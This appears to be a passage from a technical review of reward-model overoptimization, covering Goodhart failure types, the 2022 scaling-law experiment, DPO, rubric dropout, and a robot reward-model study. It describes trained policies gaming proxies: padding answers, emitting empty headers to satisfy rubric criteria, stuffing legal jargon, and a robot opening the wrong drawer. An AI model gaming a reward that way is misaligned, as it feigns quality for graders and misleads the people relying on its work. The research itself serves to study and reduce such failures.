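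The two models differ most clearly in the ordinary range, between 0 and 2, where lengthening an answer must raise gold reward under the extremal explanation but has no benefit under the causal one. Editing only very long answers, from 3 to 4, would not show which model is right, because gold reward would fall in both. Edits to very short answers would also mislead, because Model 3 penalizes any unusual length. Lengthening an answer from −2 to the average would raise gold reward in that model, even though length has no benefit of its own.

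The edit also has to keep knowledge fixed. If the person lengthening an answer adds a useful fact, Model 3 will look like Model 2. The test has to measure gold reward because the proxy goes up with every added word in all three models.

A policy that learns to pad effectively performs this test on its own answers. Suppose two policies both write answers averaging 2.5 standard deviations above normal, one by selection and the other by padding every answer equally. In Model 2, both gain 1.25 over the base policy. In Model 3, the policy that selects gains 1.25 and the policy that pads loses 1.25. Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning at the same average proxy reward can therefore provide some evidence, unlike either curve on its own. If quality is much lower under reinforcement learning, that would suggest padding with a feature that doesn't help. The summarization project found similar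 quality at equal proxy reward, which could mean either that its reinforcement learning mostly selected or that the features it added were useful.

### Falls caused by heavy-tailed error

Both explanations assume that the reward model misjudges some feature of the response. Random error can also make gold reward fall if extreme errors are common enough.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They examine how the average true quality of responses that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

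If the error is independent of quality and its tail falls off fast enough, as in a normal distribution, average quality keeps growing with optimization, provided quality has no upper limit. Enormous errors are then so improbable that a very high score usually requires both a good response and an error in its favor. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error. Quality then hardly matters, and its average returns to the base policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy is no worse than before optimization.

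A KL penalty doesn't prevent a policy from raising its average reward through rare responses with extreme rewards. Suppose the base policy's chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. If a policy gave responses with rewards above 1,000 a total probability of 1%, its average reward would rise by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the base policy would be 0.15 nats. If it instead gave responses with rewards above a million a total probability of 1 in 100,000, its average reward would also rise by at least 10, but the divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. The same increase in average reward therefore incurs a smaller penalty when it comes from rarer responses with higher rewards.

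El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show how much the curve's shape depends on the error's tail. In most of their cases, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of it. With exponential error, the goal improves and then levels off. With power-law error, which has a heavy tail, it rises, falls sharply and returns to where it started. In numerical calculations with log-normal error, it rose, fell, then rose higher than before, though they warn that these calculations may be unreliable. When both goal and error are normally distributed, the goal rises steadily.

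With heavy tails, even a very accurate proxy is safe only for weak selection. By one rough estimate, a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal is only enough to select the top 14% of candidates safely. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

If a proxy's error is independent of response quality, a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to exceed any given proxy score, whatever the error's distribution. Best-of-n and the ideal KL-penalized policy favour higher scores, so under independent error they can't reduce average quality below the base policy's. Independent error alone therefore can't explain a best-of-n curve that ends below the base policy's gold reward, even if the error is heavy-tailed.

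Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. The researchers then searched for token sequences that would maximize Starling's score. A policy that output the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03, far less than a heavy-tailed reward would allow at that divergence.

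This is fairly good evidence against heavy-tailed error in those two models, though a stronger search might find sequences with higher scores. Since independent, light-tailed error shouldn't cause a fall, the paper attributes the falls that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and quality. It also allows that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

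### When error depends on quality

A proxy's error can depend on quality even when it averages zero at every level of quality, as in an example from Kwa and colleagues. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. For responses within one standard deviation of average quality, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for all others the proxy is exactly right. Selecting for higher and higher scores eventually brings average quality back to zero, because the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large errors. If the better responses had errors with the same standard deviation, average quality would grow without limit, so making the reward model more accurate on excellent responses makes the outcome of optimization worse here.

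Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more generally. When goal and error are jointly normal, the average goal among cases with a proxy above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If the goal varies more than the error does, the fraction is positive and the goal keeps growing. Model 1 is a case of this. The error there is L − I, which gives a = 1, b = 0.8 and c = −0.4, and the fraction comes to 0.6, the slope found earlier. Dependence alone, then, doesn't produce a rise and fall. In the jointly normal case the relation between proxy and goal is a straight line, and a straight line has no peak.

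In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low. Optimization drives the goal from its starting average of 1 to its minimum of zero. This happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect from the results for independent error. In this example, the connection between large errors and poor outcomes matters more than how heavy the tail is.

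El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that dependence between the proxy's error and the goal can do unlimited harm. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, so an ordinary check of the proxy's accuracy would find nothing wrong. But the error has a heavier tail when the goal is lower, so optimizing the proxy drives the goal towards minus infinity.

Models 2 and 3 also have errors that depend on quality. In Model 2 the error is 0.2L², so the proxy overrates an answer more as its length gets farther from average. Kwa and colleagues' diagnosis is therefore compatible with both the extremal and the causal explanation. It shows that error and quality are related, but not whether length or any other feature ever improved answers.

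### Falls caused by what the proxy leaves out

Gold reward can also fall when every feature the proxy rewards is good in any amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a proxy that covers only some of the things people care about when resources are limited. Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space cap the sum of their squares at 100.

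Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and variety are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose that revenue and engagement quality both start at 1, variety and well-being both start at 7, for a total of 16, and none of the four can go below 0. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. After that, variety and well-being fall by more than revenue and engagement quality rise. When variety and well-being reach 0, revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07 each and the total is 14.1, less than at the start.

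Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that something similar happens under fairly broad conditions. Roughly, the conditions are that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad, and that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough to do serious damage. Optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually makes total utility arbitrarily low, with any optimization algorithm. Diminishing returns on each attribute help create these conditions.

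A reward model could fail in the same way. Suppose it rewards worked examples but gives no credit for warnings about exceptions, and the policy's answers are limited to 300 words. The first few examples improve the answer, but later ones replace the warnings, and gold reward falls.

This looks extremal on the curve, but a dose-response test would give a different result from any of the three models. If an editor adds examples, keeps every warning, and can let the answer exceed 300 words, gold reward rises with each addition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this for their own model. Every gain in the proxy is a real gain if the optimizer leaves the omitted attributes unchanged and the proxy weighs the included ones correctly. If the answer has to stay within 300 words, each new example displaces something else, and gold reward rises and then falls, as in Model 2. A test of whether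 examples themselves become harmful therefore has to let the answer grow.

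## The 2022 scaling-law experiment and its authors' diagnosis

Later studies of overoptimization mostly start from an experiment that Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran at OpenAI in 2022. They measured the curve closely enough to fit formulas to it, then matched the formulas' terms to types of Goodhart failure. They expected the fall in gold reward to be mainly extremal. The measurements are careful, but the matching assumes that causal failure can't produce a fall, which is true only in the simplest case.

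### The set-up

The gold model that stood in for human labellers had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring response always counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 for training the proxies and 10,000 for testing them.

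The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller ones but left them out because they did little better than guessing.

They used PPO for reinforcement learning and set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of runs. They shifted every reward model's scores to give the base policy an average of zero, so a gold reward below zero means the policy scored worse than before optimization.

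### Two formulas and where they peak

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning it fitted

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β take different values for the two methods. In both formulas α drives the rise and β the fall.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1.

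| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d where the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Under best-of-n, the gain in gold reward falls back to zero at twice the distance where it peaks, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, or 7.4 times its KL divergence. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, gold reward peaks at 4 nats and returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt to reach.

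Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This prediction extrapolated less far than the sample counts suggest, since d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2.

The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. In the version published in 2023, Gao and colleagues say they chose its form after seeing all the data, then fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked the result against the rest. The formula also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed the slope but made the extrapolations substantially worse. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method.

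### What moved the curve

Larger proxies gave better gold rewards. β fell smoothly for both methods as the proxy grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. α also changed smoothly for best-of-n, but it hardly depended on proxy size for reinforcement learning, so the researchers could hold it constant there. If α stays at 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the reinforcement-learning peak moves from about 7 nats to 20 nats and rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

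More comparisons also helped, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiment produced no explicit law for data size. Below a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

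Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization, having started from a better position. Both policies reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's faults faster.

At any given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one but the same gold reward. The penalty therefore improved gold reward no more than stopping early would have. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

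In a forum discussion of the paper, Leo Gao (posting as leogao) had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and that the extra steps "do something weird". The result does show that some of these runs were not pure selection. The ideal KL-penalized policy has exactly one proxy reward at each KL divergence, so two runs with the same divergence and different proxy rewards can't both be ideal.

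### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal proxy reward

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n during both the rise and the fall in gold reward. Without a KL penalty, the divergence under reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. A policy can also drift in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods.

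When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward.

If padding with useless features were the main reason gold reward falls, reinforcement learning should produce lower gold reward than selection alone at equal proxy reward. Its gold reward does lag early on, but it reaches a higher peak, contrary to that prediction. Most of the fall therefore probably comes from a fault that selection alone can expose. This doesn't settle whether the features the proxy rewards ever improved a response.

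### The diagnosis

The 2022 version of the paper discusses each of the four types of Goodhart failure. Regressional failure explains part of the early shortfall. Proxy reward grows roughly linearly with d, so Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional failure.

Gao et al. expected extremal failure to be "primarily responsible" for the fall in gold reward and mostly responsible for β. As optimization proceeds, responses move outside the proxy's training range, and its scores stop tracking gold reward. On this reading, β is smaller for larger proxies because they are more robust.

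Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure and expected it to look similar in their experiments, limiting the rise in gold reward without causing a fall. They left adversarial failure aside because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

The paper uses answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal failure, much as in the earlier long-answer example. The researchers didn't test which explanation applied to length or any other feature. They inferred the type of failure from the shape of the curve.

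The published version leaves out the extremal and causal passages but keeps the regressional argument. It concludes only that the fall requires either a different kind of noise or another type of Goodhart failure, which is as much as the data support.

One commenter on the forum doubted that the terms of the formula could measure separate types of failure, because they saw no reason for the effects to be "so neatly" separable. leogao replied that regressional failure could be separated cleanly at least where the proxy equals the gold reward plus well-behaved noise, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

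### Why simple noise can't cause the fall

The regressional argument has a proof behind it. Let X be the gold reward and Z an independent error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, then among responses with proxy reward c the average gold reward is

c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, gold reward is on average half the proxy reward. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy reward means a higher gold reward on average. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds for any other error distribution confined to a very small range.

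Efron's 1965 theorem extends the result to independent variables with log-concave densities, according to the mathematical review *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014). A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, as with normal, uniform and exponential distributions. If gold reward and error are independent and both have log-concave densities, average gold reward can never fall as proxy reward rises.

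Heavy-tailed errors don't qualify, since they can make gold reward rise and then fall back to its starting level, as the previous section explained. Light-tailed errors can also break the rule if they form two clusters. Suppose gold reward is standard normal, and a quirk adds 6 points to the proxy score of a random 1% of responses, regardless of quality. With 20 samples, usually none has the bonus, and the winner's average gold reward is 1.54. With 200 samples, one or two usually have the bonus and beat the rest, so the winner is chosen from very few responses and the average drops to 0.83. With 1,000 samples, about ten have the bonus, and choosing the best of those brings the average back up to 1.50.

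A fall rules out log-concave independent noise, but only a fall below the base policy's level would rule out all independent noise, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also notes. Both of Gao and colleagues' formulas eventually go below zero, but for best-of-n this may happen only far beyond any practical number of samples.

A simpler reason to doubt independence is that the proxy's error and the gold reward both depend on the text of the response. The gold model's labels contained no random mistakes, so the error is whatever the proxy failed to learn about the gold model, and nothing in the set-up would keep it unrelated to the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues likewise suggest that policies optimized for high error may activate features in the proxy that are undesirable under the true reward. Independence is hard to check directly, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe it as an open difficulty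 to decide from a sample whether the error depends on the goal.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the same reasoning in reverse, concluding that regressional failure is dominant where gold reward hardly drops as KL divergence grows. But the lack of a drop doesn't rule out causal reliance, because a proxy that relies on a useless feature also gives a curve with no drop, as in the earlier example where length did nothing for the reader.

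### What α measures

α is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the example where length was useless, gold reward rose at 60% of the proxy's rate, exactly as it would with a suitable amount of random noise. The gap between the slopes could therefore come from noise, causal reliance or both.

The size of the gap between the slopes also depends on how one scales the proxy. After the experiments, the researchers rescaled each proxy so that its scores matched the gold model's confidence on held-out comparisons as closely as possible. This rescaling shrinks a noisy proxy's scores. In the example with equal variances, it would roughly halve them and remove most of the regressional gap. A small gap is therefore not good evidence that a proxy has little noise, or that its features are causal.

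### What a fall under best-of-n leaves open

Best-of-n only selects among responses, so its decline can't be causal Goodhart in the strict sense. The set-up also rules out some other explanations. There were no labellers to make mistakes. The proxy was trained on responses from the policy, so it didn't learn from one source of text and then score another. Long responses couldn't have come from better-informed writers than short ones, because a single model wrote them all.

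Even so, responses like the winning ones were rare in the training data. Of the 180,000 responses in the 90,000 training comparisons, on average only about 180 would be in the top thousandth for their prompt by any score fixed in advance, and about three would be in the top 60,000th. At large n, best-of-n therefore picks responses of a kind the proxy was rarely trained on, though they come from the same policy. In this sense Gao and colleagues were right to call the fall extremal, because the relation between proxy and gold reward no longer holds at the top of the range.

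But a proxy's failure at high scores doesn't show that its features caused quality at lower scores. Model 2 (length helps, then hurts) and Model 3 (knowledge helps, and unusual length is a nuisance) from the previous section both fit the formula d(α − βd) exactly, even though the proxy in Model 3 relies entirely on a feature that never improved an answer.

Gao and colleagues' claim that causal failure looks regressional therefore holds when a feature is merely useless, but not when it is useless in moderation and harmful in excess, as length, flattery and heavy formatting plausibly are. Their fit does not show how much of β comes from such harmful features.

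### Whether a shrinking β favours either explanation

β fell smoothly as proxies grew, and Gao and colleagues naturally took this as growing robustness. Both explanations predict it.

Under the extremal explanation, a larger proxy could learn more of the bend in the relation between length and quality. If a proxy in Model 2 learned half of the bend, its score would stop rising at 5 standard deviations above average length. Optimization would then not push most answers past that point, and gold reward would fall less.

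Under the causal explanation, a larger proxy could learn to recognize knowledge directly and rely less on length. In Model 3, β is 0.4 if the proxy scores length alone, 0.32 if it weights length and knowledge equally, and 0.14 if it scores knowledge alone. β declines just as smoothly, although the proxy improves in a quite different way.

The behaviour of α looks more promising as a test. In the reinforcement-learning formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1, because log 1 is zero. Under ideal optimization, learning half of the bend in Model 2 raises the gain at d = 1 only from 1.01 to 1.06, while giving knowledge equal weight in Model 3 raises it from 1.01 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that α hardly changed with proxy size under reinforcement learning, which looks more like Model 2.

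This supports the extremal explanation, but only weakly. Under best-of-n, where the formula is well behaved near the start, α did change with proxy size. Larger proxies also generally predicted the gold model's preferences better, so one would expect larger early gains from them under either explanation. The constant α may therefore reflect how PPO moves through its first few nats more than anything the proxies learned.

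### Training in rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model periodically on fresh comparisons. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy each time. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

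R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra gold reward is βd log k. It depends on β, not on α, so the forum post predicts that training in rounds will reduce extremal failure but not regressional failure.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round that stops at its peak reaches a gold reward of 1.79. Splitting the same distance into two rounds would raise this to 3.03. The predicted reward grows without limit as the number of rounds k increases, which can't be right, and Gao and colleagues say the formula must break down below some minimum distance per round. Short rounds stay near d = 0, where the formula's slope is infinite, so the prediction relies most on the part of the curve that the formula describes worst. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later found in simulations that overoptimization diminished from round to round, but that the improvements began to level off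 after three rounds.

If fresh comparisons helped, that wouldn't identify the type of failure either. New comparisons among very long answers would show that the longest ones are worse, whether length had once improved answers or had only been correlated with knowledge.

### What "causal" can mean when the gold reward is a model

The gold reward in this experiment is a function of the prompt and the response's text, so a writer's knowledge can affect it only through the words. Here, the claim that length doesn't cause quality can only mean that making a response longer doesn't change the gold model's score when the other features that affect the score stay fixed.

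This makes the question precise, but developers care about a slightly different one. The gold model was trained on human comparisons and may have learned to reward length. If so, length does raise gold reward in the experiment, and a proxy that rewards length is correct by definition, whatever readers would think of the answers. A spurious feature that both models reward equally produces no gap between their scores and no fall in gold reward.

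For this reason, Gao and colleagues say in the published version that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. The proxies ranged from one two-thousandth to half of the gold model's parameter count, so some of the improvement with size could come from larger proxies sharing more of the gold model's faults.

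One of the paper's sample prompts is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10, best-of-n chose "A sponge", the usual answer, which received a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which received −0.34. At n = 30,000, it chose a sentence calling a pothole a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, which received 0.55, more than the sponge. The paper warns that single prompts don't follow the average trend, but this example shows that gold reward can recover while the answer still looks bad to a human reader.

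On the forum, leogao listed three gaps between a trained policy and what people want. Reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar text, they don't capture their training data perfectly, and the data don't fully reflect what people intended. The experiment covers the first two. He suggested that the third may account for most of the difficulty in specifying the right goal for an AI system.

A gold reward that can score any text makes a dose-response test easy to run. Gao and colleagues report no such test, and scored only the unedited responses that their policies produced.

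## Later curves: other training methods, larger data sets, rubrics and robots

Since 2022, researchers have found overoptimization in training methods that need no separate reward model, in training against written rubrics, and in robots. Most of their curves fit both the extremal and the causal explanation because, like the 2022 curves, they average gold reward over unedited outputs. The studies that also split that average by kind of failure, or changed the reward to see which failures went away, offer better evidence.

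### Training without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains a policy on the comparisons themselves. It rearranges the formula for the best KL-penalized policy so that the reward is on the left:

r(y) = β log [π(y)/π_base(y)] + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can then adjust the policy until its probabilities predict the labellers' choices, with the first term serving as an implicit reward.

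Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, that use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths for each. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the data set.

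The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula.

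The fit is surprising because each curve in the 2022 experiment followed one fixed proxy under increasing optimization, while the points on a DPO curve belong to different proxies. In DPO, every penalty strength and every checkpoint has its own implicit reward. If the same formula describes both kinds of curve, it probably doesn't identify a particular flaw in a proxy.

Rafailov and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur without a misleading feature. Suppose the data contain two responses, each preferred once, and a third response never appears. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the first two, so it can be just as low when the policy gives nearly all its probability to the third as when it splits its output evenly between the first two. In a toy problem with a single preference between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences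 outside the data. As in the extremal explanation, the failure occurs outside the training data, but it happens because the data don't determine the policy's behaviour there, not because a real relation has broken down.

### Length in the direct methods

For each DPO policy, Rafailov and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in implicit reward a response's length could explain. Length explained more of it in smaller models and at smaller KL divergences. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to move from the base policy, relies on simpler features.

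The smallest model relied most on length and overoptimized soonest, which might suggest that length caused the decline. But length explained the largest share of the implicit reward at small KL divergences, before most of the decline. Its total effect could still have grown later if the implicit reward varied enough more to offset the smaller share. This measurement shows how much a policy relied on length, not whether length helped readers.

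The researchers then added a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its win rate still rose and then fell, so length can't have been the only cause of the decline. At small KL divergences, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful, or GPT-4 may have been biased toward longer summaries.

Within each model size, they found no clear relation between win rate and how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences. So Gao and colleagues' suspicion that equal loss means equal robustness doesn't seem to apply to the direct methods.

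### More comparisons and a higher peak

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply the formula for data size that the 2022 experiment lacked. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers paired these responses and used the gold model to choose between them in 300,000 comparisons.

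They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. With M as the number of comparisons, the peak for the smallest proxies followed

peak = a + b√(log M),

which accounted for 99.2% of the variation between them. A straight line in M accounted for 57.1%.

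The formula comes from a very simple model, in which every response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of these suit any given prompt. The policy knows nothing about the others, so at best it can find the highest of about 2pM draws. The chance that a normal draw lies more than x standard deviations above average shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the highest of m draws lies near √(2 log m). A KL budget of K nats limits the gain in a similar way. Together the two limits give

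gain ≤ σ√(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)]).

In this model, 500 times as many comparisons would justify moving about 6.2 nats farther from the base policy.

The formula fits so well partly because it changes slowly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55 and is nearly linear in log M. A formula using log M itself accounted for 99.0% of the variation. It did slightly better than the square root when the smallest proxies had noisy labels, but the square root did significantly better with the larger proxies and clean labels.

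The formula can also fit when the model's assumptions aren't exactly true. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards for four prompts and found that they weren't normally distributed and had longer tails on the low side. The formula still fitted, even after random noise changed a third of the labels.

The responses in this model have no features. Comparing two responses gives information only about those two, except through p, which represents how well the data generalize across prompts. A real proxy has to score responses outside its training data, so it must rely on features such as length or signs of knowledge. Because the model leaves out such features, it can't show whether they improve an answer.

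The model also doesn't explain why gold reward falls. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy harder never lowers average gold reward, which only levels off. Something the model leaves out must therefore cause the decline in real curves.

### Dropping items from a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, and a grader marks each one as met or not met. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, described earlier, the gap between the weaker grader's scores and the stronger grader's grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

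To address this, they left out a random set of criteria at each training step. They graded all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The table gives the stronger grader's scores, in percent, for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
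| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria changed the peaks only slightly but reduced the later decline. When no criteria were dropped, the policy's responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied generic criteria such as "well-organized" but added little content. When the cheap grader was wrong, it almost always scored responses too high.

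On science questions, dropping half the criteria helped most with demanding content. At step 600, responses met 55.9% of the criteria requiring comparisons, up from 41.9% without dropout. For criteria requiring examples, dropout raised the rate only from 59.5% to 63.4%.

The extremal and causal explanations both predict this improvement. Dropping criteria keeps the policy from adding too many headers if headers help only up to a point, and it makes empty headers a less reliable source of reward if headers merely accompany good answers. Yang and colleagues explain the mechanism by comparing criteria to the units of a neural network, but they describe this account as an intuition.

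They did find some evidence that dropout does more than slow optimization. In longer runs, after the first pass through the data, they compared policies at points where the cheap grader wrongly credited the same share of criteria. The policy trained with dropout had the higher gold score at every point on medical questions and at nearly every one on science questions. But they had only one run per condition.

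Two variations suggest that the decline depends on a few criteria reliably giving reward. If two criteria measure nearly the same thing and each is dropped separately with a 50% chance, both disappear only 25% of the time, so a shortcut that satisfies both usually keeps some of its reward. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately. Another method, which gave more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between responses, scored 27.0% on medical questions late in training, lower than ordinary training.

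### A proxy made of features that don't help

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length but ignored the answer. In this experiment we know that the rewarded features don't make an answer correct.

The researchers tracked a true reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. The true reward stayed near zero throughout training while the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

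The two gold measures give different curves for the same policy because they treat missing answers differently. A missing answer lowers accuracy but scores zero on the true reward. As the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, accuracy collapsed, but the true reward curve stayed nearly flat. The test figures imply that the true reward fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03.

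The harm probably came from a lack of space. Responses grew from 136 tokens to about 250, close to the limit of 256, and the instructions put the answer at the end. As in the earlier case where worked examples displaced warnings, a feature that was harmless in itself crowded out something useful. Sahoo and Shenk note that the model might instead have learned to avoid answering, and that testing it with a higher limit would settle this.

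Accuracy didn't rise before it fell. At three early checkpoints, on a smaller set of 84 questions, it was 50%, 44% and 33%. The causal explanation predicts an initial rise only if the useless feature accompanies quality in the base policy's responses, and that apparently wasn't the case here.

### A failure that the average hides

Gold reward can also rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. The proxy was Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of an attempt against a written instruction. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it opened the upper drawer instead. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

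| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer's scores barely separated a success from an attempt that opened the wrong drawer. The proxy still looked accurate overall, because most failures made little progress and got low scores. A plot of the success rate alone would also have shown Robometer working.

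The reweighting formula from earlier explains the result. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average proxy reward is above the average for all attempts. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Training therefore made both outcomes more common, while attempts that achieved little became rarer.

Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter most. If wrong-drawer attempts get those scores, they eventually displace successes, and the success rate falls. Luo and colleagues saw this in two runs with a more restricted policy. With the same flaw in the reward model, the curve can therefore rise or fall depending on how hard the policy is optimized.

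They also used the base policy's scores to predict what would happen in a second task, before training on it. The robot had to stack a particular cube, and they predicted that wrong-cube stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% of attempts to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

The last row of the table reports a further test. After each attempt, the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-drawer attempts and barely changed for successes. Training on the new scores almost eliminated the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not have this effect.

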